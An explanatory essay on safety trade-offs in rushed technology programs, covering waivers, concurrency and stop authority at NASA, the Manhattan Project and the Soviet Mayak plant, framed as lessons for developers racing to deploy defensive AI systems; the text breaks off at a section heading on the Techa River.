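# Safety in emergency technology programs, and what it implies for a race to build defenses against dangerous AI

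## What a crash program is and how its safety can be judged

A crash program is an effort that puts speed above cost and normal procedure because the people in charge think delay is dangerous. Governments have started most of the well-known ones, usually in wartime or in fear of a rival. Crash programs produced the first atomic bombs and the first long-range missiles. To save time, managers spent money they might lose and ran steps in parallel that engineers would normally do in sequence. Sometimes they also skipped tests. The effect on safety depends heavily on which of these methods they chose.

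The word "crash" comes from the submarine crash dive, an emergency descent in which the crew shortens or skips the usual steps. American military laboratories borrowed it early in the Second World War. In late 1940 the Army's Signal Corps Laboratories built eighteen radar sets on a "crash" basis, outside normal purchasing channels. From 1941 the armed services placed "crash production" orders with the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for hand-built sets that troops could use while factories prepared for mass production. Glass (1988), in *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, puts that laboratory's wartime output at 150 different radar systems. By 1944 the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the agency that led American wartime research, had made "crash procurement" an official category,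 meaning a small run of equipment urgently needed in the field, with deliveries starting months before the manufacturer's production line could supply it. People began to apply the term to whole national efforts only later.

AI developers now face the same kind of choice. Some expect that careless developers or hostile users will soon have AI systems that can do serious damage. One response is to rush to release a defensive AI system, meaning one built to find, block or repair harm done by other AI systems or their users. An example is a program that patches software flaws before an attacker's AI can exploit them. The developer then has to weigh action risk, that its own system causes a catastrophe, against inaction risk, that a less careful developer causes one while it waits. How cautious it can be depends on its lead time, which is how far it is ahead of the next developer. With a lead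 of nine months, it can spend up to nine months on safety without being overtaken. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that the AI industry already has habits that preceded older disasters, including talk of an "AI race" and safety reviews with no power to veto a release. They have little patience with speculation about AI catastrophes and focus on systems already in use, but they also reject the idea that AI is too new for the old lessons to apply.

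### Four ways to gain time

A safeguard is any test, margin, barrier, rule or person meant to prevent an accident or limit its harm. Examples include the shield around a reactor and an inspector who can refuse to sign a form. Each way of gaining time affects safeguards differently.

The simplest way to speed up a program is to spend more on hiring people, running night shifts and paying suppliers to prioritize its orders. This can be done without changing any safeguards, although tired and newly hired workers make mistakes. Extra spending also stops helping at some point. Kroll and colleagues cite a classic finding from software engineering that adding programmers to a project often slows it down because there is more to coordinate.

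Managers can also pay for parallel attempts at one problem. Elmer Staats, then the US government's chief auditor, told a congressional committee in 1969 that if one design has to be dropped late in development, another is at about the same stage. His testimony is excerpted in Acquisition Talk's *Staats testimony on prototyping and parallel undocumented development* (2018). Acquisition Talk adds that the two teams learn from each other's errors, so the second attempt can improve safety as well as protect the schedule.

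Concurrency means starting production or deployment before design and testing are finished. It usually involves production at risk, which means making a product before anyone knows it works and accepting that the money may be lost. OSRD invested in factory capacity "at risk" during the war, according to LSE's *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects of the World War* (2023). Congress's audit office, GAO, also applies the term "concurrency" to programs that start designing a product while the underlying technology is still immature.

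The last of these is the waiver, a formal permission to skip a rule or test that would normally apply. The space shuttle was not a crash program, but it had launch dates to meet and provides a clear example. Shortly before *Columbia*'s last flight in 2003, tests showed that several of the rings joining the booster rockets to the fuel tank were too weak. The rule required a safety factor of 1.4, meaning that a ring had to bear 1.4 times the greatest load expected in flight. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the chair of a meeting lowered the factor to 1.25 to keep the launch schedule, after a cursory briefing and without a full technical review. The rings did not cause the loss of the shuttle.

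Concurrency and waivers are easy to confuse because both let a program reach production "before testing is complete". A hypothetical schedule shows the difference. Suppose a device needs ten months of design, then eight months of testing, including a six-month endurance test. Building the factory and the first batch takes another six months.

| | In sequence | Overlapped | With a waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
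| Design | months 1–10 | months 1–10 | months 1–10 |
| Tests | months 11–18 | months 11–18 | months 11–12, no endurance test |
| Factory and first batch | months 19–24 | months 11–16, then storage | months 13–18 |
| First use | after month 24 | after month 18 | after month 18 |

Both shortcuts save six months. Suppose the design has a part that cracks after five months of wear. In the overlapped schedule, the endurance test exposes the crack in month 17, while the first batch is still in a warehouse. The managers scrap or rebuild the batch, losing money and perhaps all the time they had gained. With the waiver, the device ships after month 18 and the part cracks while someone is using it.

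The overlap is this harmless only if the managers ship nothing until testing ends. If they ship the first batch as soon as it is ready, after month 16, they save two more months and still run every test. But people then spend those two months using a device that hasn't been fully tested, and a bad result could come too late to protect them. A full warehouse also gives managers a reason to interpret an ambiguous test result favorably.

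Glass turned the overlap into a number. Let *t*₁ be the start of a weapon's first realistic field tests, *t*₂ their end and *p* the date on which managers approve production. Then

concurrency = (*t*₂ − *p*) / (*t*₂ − *t*₁) × 100.

The result is the percentage of testing time that remains when production is approved. If the tests in the table count as field tests, the overlapped schedule scores 100 and the sequential one scores 0. The schedule with the waiver also scores 0, because its managers approve production only after the last test they plan to run. The formula measures overlap and does not account for tests removed from the schedule.

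Glass used this measure to compare 14 American weapons from the 1970s. Concurrency had a correlation of 0.38 with growth in unit cost, which accounts for about 14 percent of the variation, and a correlation of only 0.12 with delay. The link to cost also depends heavily on one weapon. The four most concurrent weapons ended up at 288 percent of their planned unit cost on average, against 193 percent for the five least concurrent. Without the Copperhead artillery shell, the most concurrent group's average falls to 208 percent, below that of the middle group. The Army approved production of the Pershing I missile more than two years before field testing began, and the program met its main goals without significant cost increases or delays. But the Army also bought 146 DIVAD anti-aircraft guns before tests raised doubts about them, and that program ended in 1985. These figures don't support the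 idea that overlap by itself ruins a program, but they cover only cost and schedule, not accident rates.

### Who can stop the work

Stop authority is the power to halt or delay the work, held by a person or body that is not responsible for the schedule. For example, a safety office has stop authority if a launch requires its signature and the launch program does not control its budget. NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the slightest sign of a problem. But the board found that the safety offices at NASA's centers got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to check, and that no independent safety body had the power to halt a critical part of a mission. In 2002, a task force had suggested that launch approval require "three keys", one held by NASA, one by the contractor and one by an independent safety body.

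The board went further and asked for an engineering authority that alone could grant waivers, with funding from headquarters and no responsibility for schedule or cost. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, in a report by Graham Warwick for FlightGlobal. Such an authority could be part of the organization. Another member explained, in an exchange transcribed by SpaceRef, that it needed to be separate from the program that had a deadline to meet.

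Some organizations work this way. In the US Navy's SUBSAFE program, which guards submarines against flooding, a program manager cannot change a safety requirement without approval from the body that owns it, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the program had few waivers. For Air Force launches, the independent Aerospace Corporation checks each rocket and certifies that it is ready. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9 percent for those launches and 14.6 percent for commercial ones. Independent certification may help explain the gap, but military and commercial launches may also differ in many other ways.

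Formal power is of little use to someone who no longer sees a problem. Normalization of deviance means coming to accept a known fault because nothing has gone wrong yet. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* traces the phrase's popularity to a 1996 book by the sociologist Diane Vaughan about the 1986 loss of *Challenger*. Hot gas had been eroding the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets for years before one failed. Foam had also been falling off the fuel tank for years before a piece fatally damaged the shuttle *Columbia*.

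Nobody hid either fault, but the evidence misled the engineers, as Vaughan describes in *System Effects*. A flight with damage would be followed by one with less or none, which suggested that they had fixed the problem. Some incidents were so odd that nobody expected a repeat, and others became so frequent that they looked like normal operation. Senior reviewers relied on the same engineers for information and approved what they were told. Because of schedule pressure, NASA would not take the time to thoroughly study ambiguous faults that the shuttle seemed to tolerate, though it did halt flights for plainly dangerous ones, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine.

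### Four questions and an accident record

These terms let us ask the same four questions about programs as different as building a bomb and developing a vaccine. What did the managers speed up, and how? Which safeguards did they keep, and which did they cut? Who had stop authority, and did they use it? What accidents followed?

Answering the last question requires dividing the number of deaths by the hours worked, because a count alone reveals little about how dangerous the work was. For example, a building site might have 50,000 workers and a laboratory 1,000, all working 2,000 hours a year. If 20 people die on the site in a year and two die in the laboratory, the site has one death for every five million hours and the laboratory has one for every million. The laboratory is five times as dangerous, even though it has a tenth of the deaths. Injury rates can be calculated the same way, although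 organizations differ more in what they record as an injury than in what they record as a death.

A different problem is that a short run of successes is weak evidence of safety. The shuttle flew 24 times without a disaster before *Challenger*, and Vaughan notes that this run strengthened NASA's belief that the vehicle was fit for routine service. If each flight carries a risk *p*, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁴. At a risk of one in twenty per flight, which no airline would tolerate, that chance is still 29 percent. A single good outcome can also mislead. *Columbia* scattered debris over Texas and Louisiana, and searchers recovered some 84,000 pieces, but nobody on the ground was hurt. A study for the Columbia Accident Investigation Board put the chance of at least one serious injury at between 9 and 24 percent, so the lack of injuries was likely, though many people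 called it a miracle. Nor did it show that shuttle flights were safe for people on the ground, because the shuttle's path home often crossed major cities.

An accident count can also miss delayed harm, which appears years later or falls on people outside the program. For example, a worker who breathes in radioactive dust in 1945 may develop lung cancer in 1970. By then the program may be over, and no accident log will include the illness. Near misses often go unrecorded too. Definitions can also lower the count. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that quality inspectors at the Kennedy Space Center were using a separate category, "processing debris", for some of the loose objects that the rest of the industry calls foreign object debris. The board called such definitions "statistically deceptive".

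Even a complete count needs a comparison, because people also die in programs that nobody is rushing. The useful figure is the difference between what happened and what would have happened at normal speed, but there is seldom any evidence of the latter. Glass had the same problem with costs. The Defense Department never drew up a slower plan for the weapons it rushed, so nobody could say what the rush had cost. He suggested that Congress might ask for such a plan. The nearest substitutes are accident rates in the same industry in the same years, the organization's own record before the rush began, and statistical studies of deadlines. All of them are rough, since a wartime explosives plant, for instance, has no peacetime equivalent of the same size.

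Finally, the programs that people remember are a biased sample. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* observes that people who want to copy the American war effort often invoke the Manhattan Project, although atomic fission was one of dozens of programs that OSRD started. Glass's sample of 14 weapons has a similar bias, because he could include only those that reached the troops. His correlations therefore omit DIVAD, perhaps the most embarrassing concurrent program of its decade. This kind of bias can make hurried programs look either safer or more dangerous than they were. Some are famous because they succeeded, and admirers forgive their risks, while others are famous because they killed someone and investigators recorded what had gone wrong. Few books cover the hurried programs that hurt nobody and achieved little.

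## The Manhattan Project, 1942–1946

The Manhattan Project was the American program that built the first atomic bombs. The Army Corps of Engineers took charge of it in August 1942, and General Leslie Groves became its director the next month. Its leaders hurried because they feared that Germany would get a bomb first. They pursued two bomb materials at once. Workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, from the ordinary kind, while workers at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium in nuclear reactors. Scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed and assembled the bombs. Much of the work began before the steps it depended on were finished. *The Human Plutonium Injection Experiments* (Moss and Eckhardt, 1995) reports that planners were at work on the large plutonium reactors before anyone had achieved a chain reaction.

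### The official record

From January 1943 to June 1945, people worked 547,883,796 hours under the project's safety program. Work accidents caused 3,879 disabling injuries, including 62 deaths. An injury counted as disabling if it killed someone or kept them off work the next day. These figures come from an official safety history by the Manhattan District (1947), the Army organization that ran the project. They work out to 0.11 deaths and 7.08 disabling injuries per million hours.

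| | Hours (millions) | Deaths | Deaths per million hours | Disabling injuries per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 345.8 | 54 | 0.16 | 6.82 |
| Plants and laboratories | 185.7 | 7 | 0.04 | 7.79 |
| Government employees | 16.4 | 1 | 0.06 | 4.58 |
| All | 547.9 | 62 | 0.11 | 7.08 |

Most of the dead were construction workers. Per hour worked, construction was about four times as deadly as work in the plants and laboratories, despite the new hazards there.

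The District reported injury rates 62 percent below those of comparable private industry. In its detailed tables, it compared the project with national rates from the Department of Labor. At those rates, 156 people would have died, so the District credited its safety program with saving 94 lives. By the same comparison, the project had 70 percent fewer disabling injuries and lost 57 percent fewer working days.

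The project's safety record in construction was good by every available standard. Its death rate in 1944 was 0.14 per million hours, against 0.44 in the Department of Labor's figures for private builders, 0.31 in the National Safety Council's and 0.33 on the Army's other new building sites. The record of the plants and laboratories was less exceptional. They had 8.09 disabling injuries per million hours in 1944, less than half the rate for all manufacturing but more than the 6.50 of the Army's Ordnance Department, which made conventional weapons. The Ordnance Department had a higher death rate, but the project's rate for that year is based on only three deaths.

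The Atomic Energy Commission's *Operational accidents and radiation exposure experience* covers the project and its civilian successor from 1943 to 1975. The rate over that period was 2.75 lost-time injuries per million hours worked, well under half the wartime rate. Haste may explain some of the difference, but so may the unusually large share of construction in the wartime work.

The official count of 62 deaths also leaves people out. It excludes suppliers on ordinary contracts and Los Alamos, which Groves's office in Washington supervised directly. It does include many smaller sites, which had about 15 percent of the hours. Wellerstein (2015), in *How to die at Los Alamos*, and the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Article on Deaths during the Manhattan Project* both overlook these sites and attribute the 62 deaths to Oak Ridge and Hanford.

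Los Alamos had its own list, which Wellerstein found and summarized. It records 24 deaths between February 1943 and September 1946, and only four of the dead were scientists. A laborer named Jose Montoya died when an unsupported ditch, eight feet deep, collapsed on him. Two more laborers died when the accelerator stuck on the dump truck taking them to lunch. The list also includes deaths unrelated to the work, such as that of a ten-year-old boy who drowned in a pond.

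A rough calculation suggests that Los Alamos was more dangerous than the rest of the project. Of the twelve people on the list who died before July 1945, eight appear to have died in work accidents. At the end of 1944 the laboratory had about 5 percent of the project's workforce. If it also worked 5 percent of the hours, its death rate was about 0.3 per million hours, between two and three times the District's. With so few deaths the estimate could easily be wrong, but including Los Alamos would not have improved the official record.

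### How the safety program worked

The District required its main contractors to run an accident-prevention program and held them accountable for their subcontractors' accidents. A contractor with 1,000 or more workers had to employ a full-time safety engineer. With a few exceptions, the Army officer in charge of any site where people worked more than 80,000 hours a month (about 400 employees) also had to employ one. After each fatal accident, a board of officers, engineers and safety specialists looked for the cause and recommended changes. The board that investigated Montoya's death recommended reinforcing ditches in future.

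The safety engineers could only advise, because the District's rules required enforcement to stay with the ordinary supervisors. This is defensible, since a foreman who can leave safety to a specialist may stop thinking about it. In early 1944, for example, the safety staff found that supervisors were partly to blame for four out of five accidents among carpenters at Oak Ridge, and the contractors retrained the foremen. But the rule also meant that nobody in the safety organization could halt a job, and the supervisors who could were responsible for finishing it.

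The Manhattan District could have enforced the safety clauses in its contracts, but it never did so or threatened to. The Manhattan District safety history cites this as evidence of splendid cooperation. One contractor in Iowa might have given the District reason to enforce them. It had 62 disabling injuries per million hours in 1943 and 1944 and 49 in early 1945, about seven times the average for the project's plants and laboratories. The contractor's generous leave rules inflated its injury rate, but the District also blamed its inexperience and its slowness to adopt the government's safety program.

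Hasty construction created its own dangers. Men sometimes worked on four levels of a building at once, where a dropped tool could kill someone below. DuPont, the chemical company that built and ran Hanford, put up steel at night at the site of an experimental reactor. Managers responded by making workers wear hard hats, closing off holes in floors, improving the lighting and trying not to schedule dangerous jobs above other workers. At Oak Ridge, engineers put five guards on the latest high-voltage tanks, including a key that opened the doors only after someone had used it to switch off the current.

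All this cost about $2.8 million up to June 1945, or roughly a dollar per employee per month. The District defended the expense by arguing that safety sped up the work, because injured workers could not build bombs. Its favorite example was a crew that vacuumed dust from overhead beams in an Oak Ridge plant. Once the men had safety belts and lines, they worked so much faster that the job needed half as many people. This argument gave managers a reason to prevent accidents that delayed the work, but not cancers that would appear decades later.

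Secrecy removed most of the outside pressure. State labor inspectors and insurance companies usually could not enter the sites. Some contractors' units lost daily contact with their own companies' safety departments, and the safety staff could not freely share solutions between sites. The District made up for this with its own inspections and frequent visits. But these inspectors belonged to the organization they were checking, and their chief reported, through an assistant, to the District Engineer, the officer who ran the District.

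### A reactor in Chicago and three at Hanford

The first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, was a stack of graphite blocks and uranium in a court under the stands of the University of Chicago's stadium. Groves had wanted it outside the city, but construction there fell behind. Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge, moved the experiment to the campus to avoid the delay, which meant giving up the basic safeguard of distance. He did not ask the university's president, later explaining that the president would have had to refuse. When James Conant, a senior government science adviser, found out, he reportedly turned white. The story appears in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an essay published to accompany a book on the dangers of AI.

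The team still had another safeguard, a good theory of how the pile would behave. In a reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. If each generation of neutrons produces *k* times as many in the next, the reaction dies out when *k* is below 1 and grows when *k* is above 1. Just above 1, the growth is slow because about 0.65 percent of the neutrons emerge seconds or more after the split. Once *k* exceeds about 1.0065, the reaction can grow without these late neutrons, and it does so too fast for anyone to respond.

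On December 2, 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi raised *k* to about 1.0006, less than a tenth of the way to that limit. The radioactivity doubled every two minutes, as he had predicted. After 28 minutes, or 14 doublings, it had grown about 16,000-fold, and Fermi shut the pile down. The essay concludes that understanding protected Chicago better than inspectors or paperwork could have. It also concedes that Fermi might have been wrong and an unknown effect could have made part of the city uninhabitable.

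An effect the designers had not allowed for did appear two years later at Hanford, though it happened to slow the reaction. The Chicago physicists had wanted reactors with about 1,500 tubes for uranium fuel. DuPont's engineers, who were used to chemical plants that did not perform as calculated, insisted on room for 2,004. Some of the physicists resented the extra time and expense.

In September 1944 the operators started the first of Hanford's three wartime reactors. Within about a day it lost power and stopped, then started again some hours later. The cause was xenon-135, a gas that forms as the products of split uranium atoms decay. It absorbs neutrons so strongly that it can stop a chain reaction, but half of it decays in about nine hours, so the reaction can later resume. The reactor had extra tubes beyond the first 1,500, and with fuel in them it produced enough neutrons to overcome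 the xenon. It reached full power in early 1945. With only 1,500 tubes, it would have had to be redesigned, probably causing a long delay.

DuPont's margin slowed construction but saved much more time later. The engineers added the spare tubes in case the physicists had missed something, without foreseeing the xenon problem. The tubes protected production more than people, but allowing for unknown errors is useful for protecting both. The margin survived because DuPont had its own engineering standards and insisted on it.

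Planners put the Hanford reactors far from any large city, restoring the safeguard that Compton had dropped. They also gave operators more than one way to shut a reactor down. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Safety* (2014) describes 29 boron-tipped rods that could fall into the first reactor and stop the reaction. If the rods failed, operators could flood the reactor with a boron solution, which would probably have ruined it. Engineers later replaced the solution with small boron balls that workers could retrieve, so operators had less reason to hesitate in an emergency.

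### The calculation on igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, at a meeting in Berkeley led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could ignite the whole atmosphere. The bomb might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei would fuse, releasing energy that would heat more air and spread the reaction. Oppenheimer took this possibility seriously enough to travel to Michigan and tell Compton in person.

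The fire can spread only if fusion adds energy to the hot air faster than radiation carries it away. Hans Bethe, another physicist at the meeting, soon found errors in Teller's assumptions and concluded that ignition was practically impossible. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later set out the argument in a Los Alamos report. They chose assumptions that favored ignition and still found that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. The smallest ratio of loss to gain was about 1.6, at temperatures far beyond those of a fission bomb.

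The scientists investigated the hazard three years before the first test. But the people who checked the calculation were also building the bomb, and secrecy kept the number of qualified critics small. In their report, dated August 1946, a year after the test, the three physicists still recommended further work because the argument was complex and the experimental evidence was thin. Compton later gave an interviewer the impression that he would have stopped the project if the odds of disaster had exceeded about three in a million. Bethe denied that anyone had worked with such a figure. Nobody outside the project had a say in what risk was acceptable.

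### "Normal industrial practices" and plutonium

Radiation was a harder safety problem than falling steel, because its victims might feel well for years. In 1942 Compton had set up a health division in Chicago under the radiologist Robert Stone, with orders to protect the workers and the public. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Effects of Radiation* (2014), Groves became frustrated with the scientists' attempts to define and guard against hazards that still seemed abstract, because those attempts threatened to slow the work. In the spring of 1943 he set up a separate medical program with authority over Stone's. He chose Stafford Warren to lead it, a radiologist from Rochester who had worked for the Eastman company and understood the demands of industrial production. Warren also became one of Groves's few confidants and his personal doctor.

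Warren thought atomic weapons were an industry like any other and that "normal industrial practices were good enough", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. He wanted special standards only where there was proof of prompt, clear-cut biological changes. The project still took precautions. Limits on radiation doses had existed for nearly a decade before Oak Ridge, according to ORNL's *75 years of science and technology*. The Manhattan District's medical history (1946) describes limits for a long list of radioactive and chemical hazards, along with film badges, dust monitors and urine tests. But Warren's rule did not account for delayed harm. A cancer that takes twenty years to develop gives no prompt sign, so waiting for proof meant exposing people until it was too late to help them.

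Plutonium was the most difficult case because workers were already handling it before anyone knew how it would behave in the body. In January 1944 the chemist Glenn Seaborg warned Stone that his staff would soon be using relatively large amounts. Radium was a worrying precedent. In the 1920s, women who painted watch dials with it had died after it settled in their bones, and the accepted limit had since become 0.1 micrograms in the body. Stone compared the radiation from the two metals and estimated that plutonium might be 50 times less harmful, so the limit for plutonium became 0.1 × 50 = 5 micrograms.

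At the same time, Compton and Oppenheimer gave up some of the project's scarce plutonium for tests on rats. The physician Joseph Hamilton received 11 milligrams in February, about 2 percent of what the pilot reactor had produced so far. His results undermined the new limit. Much of the plutonium unexpectedly went to the liver, and after three weeks the rats were excreting it at about a tenth the rate of radium.

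Managers in Chicago and Los Alamos required masks and gloves, and checked whether workers had inhaled plutonium dust by wiping the inside of their noses. A reading of 100 counts per minute was a warning sign. In May 1944 a Los Alamos metallurgist, Ted Magel, had a reading of 11,372 after lifting the lid of a crucible without his respirator. The laboratory's safety committee told him to follow the rules, and he went on working with plutonium until he left that August. By then the laboratory had lost about 15 of its 51 grams of plutonium, some of it scattered around one building.

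The doctors needed to know when a worker had absorbed too much plutonium. They could measure plutonium in urine, but they did not know how to convert that into an amount in the body. If people excreted 0.01 percent a day, as the animals did, a worker with 5 micrograms in the body would pass only half a nanogram a day. Dust from the worker's own hands could add much more than that to the sample. In one trial, samples that workers collected at home read about ten times as high as those collected under clean conditions. Excretion rates also differed up to fivefold between animal species, so nobody could be confident about the rate in humans.

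In August 1944 Louis Hempelmann, the head of the Los Alamos health group, asked for a research program to solve these problems. Oppenheimer approved work on detection but wanted the biological work, which he noted might involve "animal or even human experimentation", done elsewhere if possible. Later that month, according to Moss and Eckhardt, Hempelmann, Warren, Oppenheimer and the chemist Joseph Kennedy agreed on a program that included giving plutonium to people.

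Between 1945 and 1947, doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium. Hymer Friedell, Warren's deputy, oversaw the first injection, at Oak Ridge, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The patient, Ebb Cade, was an apparently healthy man in his early fifties. A doctor who claimed to have given the injection later said that nobody had obtained Cade's consent. A presidential advisory committee, ACHRE, concluded in 1995 that most of the other patients had probably not consented either. None of the 18 stood to benefit. The doctors had expected some of them to die before any cancer could develop, but a few lived for more than twenty years. The committee could not determine whether the plutonium had harmed anyone.

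The injections had a protective purpose, and ACHRE accepted that nuclear workers still benefit from the results. But the doctors gave up a safeguard that should have protected patients to get a better one for workers. ACHRE called the experiments unethical and said deception had been unnecessary, since people would probably have volunteered. Wartime urgency is also a poor excuse, because the injections continued until 1947. That year the new Atomic Energy Commission decided to keep them secret, apparently because it feared lawsuits and bad publicity. The subjects and their families learned nothing until the 1970s.

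Nobody knows how many workers the project harmed in the long run, partly because its measurements had gaps. The National Academies' *Evaluation of Manhattan Project Records for Veteran Health and Exposure Assessments* (2025) describes early pocket meters that could not detect neutrons or anything a worker had inhaled. The meters also gave false alarms, so workers wore two and the staff used the lower reading. Women often received no meter. In some records, a dose of zero may mean that nobody took a measurement. Routine checks for radioactive material inside the body began only after the project ended, and the staff paid even less attention to toxic chemicals.

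### Trinity and the criticality accidents

The first test of an atomic bomb, Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945, after bad weather delayed it by an hour and a half. Until that spring, planners had worried mostly about the blast. Then two Los Alamos scientists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, calculated that fallout, the radioactive dust that settles from the cloud, could endanger people many miles away. Warren and Hempelmann sent out teams with radiation meters, and the Army kept soldiers and trucks ready to evacuate nearby settlements. Groves put secrecy first, so he did not warn the residents or move them beforehand.

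The wind carried the cloud northeast. The teams measured high radiation in a canyon about twenty miles away, and soon afterward found a family living nearby that the planners had overlooked. Warren did not order an evacuation. Five days after the test he told Groves that the dust had potentially been "a very serious hazard" over a strip about 90 miles long, and that nobody should live within 150 miles of any future test site. The Army told the public that an ammunition store had exploded.

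The planners had therefore kept monitoring and evacuation as safeguards but given up distance and warning. They gave little thought to food and water, although many local people drank rainwater from their roofs and milk from their own cows. In 2020 the National Cancer Institute estimated that the fallout might have caused up to several hundred cancers, mostly of the thyroid. The estimate is very uncertain because nobody measured how much radioactive material the residents had swallowed. The project's accident statistics do not include any harm from the fallout.

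The two best-known deaths came after Japan had announced its surrender. Los Alamos physicists were measuring how close a plutonium core was to criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself. They surrounded the core by hand with material that reflected neutrons back into it. On August 21, 1945, Harry Daghlian, aged 24, was working alone at night when he dropped a heavy metal brick onto the assembly. The burst of radiation killed him 25 days later. In May 1946 Louis Slotin, aged 35, was using a screwdriver to hold up half of a metal shell over the same core. The screwdriver slipped and the shell closed. Slotin knocked it away, but died nine days later.

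Spacers, a simple safeguard, could have kept the shell from closing in Slotin's accident, but he had removed them, as he had in earlier demonstrations that ended safely. This looks like normalization of deviance. The laboratory was still under some time pressure because it was preparing for bomb tests in the Pacific that summer, but no wartime emergency justified the method. Managers had left much to the experimenter's judgment and had continued to allow work by hand after Daghlian's death.

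Slotin's death led Los Alamos to effectively suspend criticality experiments until it had new safety rules, Wellerstein writes, and later teams operated the equipment by remote control from a separate building. The Atomic Energy Commission counted only three deaths from whole-body radiation between 1943 and 1975, and Daghlian and Slotin were two of them. Supervision remained weak in other parts of the laboratory. In August 1946, three young scientists were told to trace air currents in a canyon with balloons or other equipment that could not catch fire. They used smoke pots instead, and one exploded, killing Joshua Schwartz, aged 21, and blinding the other two. The investigators blamed the scientists' bosses for inadequate supervision.

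## The Soviet and British plutonium programs, 1945–1957

After the war, the Soviet Union and Britain each hurried to build a plutonium plant. Joseph Stalin wanted to end the American monopoly on the bomb. British ministers wanted a bomb of their own because a 1946 act of Congress had cut them off from American nuclear secrets. Both countries chose reactors with graphite cores, as at Hanford. The Soviet plant, Mayak, was in the southern Urals, and the British one, Windscale, was on the coast of northwest England. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949 and Britain in October 1952. The worst accidents at the two plants happened less than two weeks apart, in the autumn of 1957.

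### Doses and illness at Mayak

Construction of Mayak began in November 1945, and its first reactor started in June 1948. The complex was apparently modeled on Hanford and reportedly built by some 70,000 prisoners from 12 labor camps (Cochran, Norris and Suokko, *Radioactive Contamination at Chelyabinsk-65, Russia*, 1993). Workers at a radiochemical plant dissolved used uranium fuel from the reactors to extract the plutonium, and workers at another plant made the plutonium into bomb parts.

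Radiation dose is measured in sieverts. Without treatment, a dose of four or five sieverts over a short time kills about half the people who receive it. International guidelines now limit workers to an average of 20 millisieverts (0.02 sieverts) a year, and Mayak's workers received many times that.

| Years | Group | Mean external dose (millisieverts a year) | Soviet limit at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
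| 1949 | First reactor plant | 936 | 300 |
| 1949–1953 | Radiochemical plant | over 700 | 300, then 150 from 1953 |
| 1951 | All the main plants | 300 | 300 |
| 1957 | First reactor plant | 50 | 150 |

The figures for single plants come from DSA (2008), Norway's radiation safety authority, which also reports that over 30 percent of workers received more than one sievert a year in 1950 and 1951. The average for all the main plants comes from *Risk of malignant skin neoplasms in a cohort of workers* and relies on a later reconstruction of doses, so it is not strictly comparable with the single-plant figures. Both sets show a steep fall after 1953. *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation* gives averages of around 200 or more until 1953, and no more than 5 in the past twenty years. It also reports that workers had no respirators from 1949 to 1958, when they were inhaling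 the most plutonium. Los Alamos had required masks in 1944.

A repair accounts for part of the 1949 figure. Early that year, corroded tubes forced managers to shut down the first reactor. They had too little uranium to throw any away, so workers pulled out the partly used fuel and sorted it at close range for reuse.

The true doses may have been higher than the recorded ones. In the foreword to *Analysis of Chronic Radiation Sickness Cases in the Population* (Kossenko, Akleyev and colleagues, 1994), the American physician Glen Reeves recalls scientists who admitted leaving their dosimeters at home when they expected a high dose. Some kept accurate records for themselves and a separate set for the safety staff. Reeves also heard of "administrative" doses, where staff recorded a number at or just below the limit for someone who had exceeded it. These are anecdotes, and nobody knows how common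 these practices were.

Soviet doctors identified a new disease among the workers and named it chronic radiation sickness. Months or years of exposure lowered patients' blood counts and disturbed their sleep, appetite and memory. Azizova, Bannikova and colleagues (2020) compiled a register of 2,068 cases among 22,377 people who joined the main plants between 1948 and 1982, or about one in eleven. Of those who fell ill, 98 percent had started work by 1954 and 71 percent worked at the radiochemical plant. Most had been exposed for only one to three years, and their average age at diagnosis was about 27. The disease was closely related to dose. Doctors diagnosed it in 0.09 percent of workers who received less than 0.2 grays and in 95 percent of those who received more than 3. (For the gamma rays in question, a gray is equivalent to a sievert.)

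The plant did keep one safeguard, medical supervision. Everyone had an examination before being hired and every year afterward. After a diagnosis, 88 percent of patients moved to jobs without radiation or left the plant. This probably saved lives, since the register attributes only four deaths directly to the disease. But managers were relying on changes in workers' blood to reveal dangerous exposure, so a worker had to become ill before the exposure stopped. By then the risk of a later cancer had already increased.

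### Who could object

Stalin put the bomb program under Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police. Boris Vannikov, who ran the directorate that built the plants, had been imprisoned under Beria in 1941. No safety body independent of Beria could halt a reactor, and nobody could complain through the courts or newspapers.

The best-known objector was the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa, who sat on Beria's committee. He objected to Beria's leadership and to copying the Americans, not to radiation doses. In late 1945 he wrote to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who waved the baton without understanding the score, and asked to leave the project. Stalin let him go. In 1946 Kapitsa lost his institute, and he spent the following years at his country house. Stalin is said to have told Beria not to touch Kapitsa, who was world-famous, but an engineer at Mayak had no such protection.

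Employees also had a lot to lose even without the threat of prison. In *The Kyshtym Explosion*, Brown describes the closed city where they lived as comfortable and well supplied, with higher wages and better housing, schools and health care than elsewhere. Anyone who complained risked losing these benefits. Applicants had to pass a political check and swear an oath of secrecy, and employees could not legally explain a problem to an outsider.

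The doctors had more influence than any other safety staff because they could get a sick worker moved. They could not close the workshop that had made the worker sick, and a replacement would receive the same dose. Doses dropped after Beria fell from power in June 1953, the year the annual dose limit was halved. His removal may have helped, but so may the engineers' five years of experience and the fact that the Soviet Union already had a working bomb.

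### Waste in the Techa River

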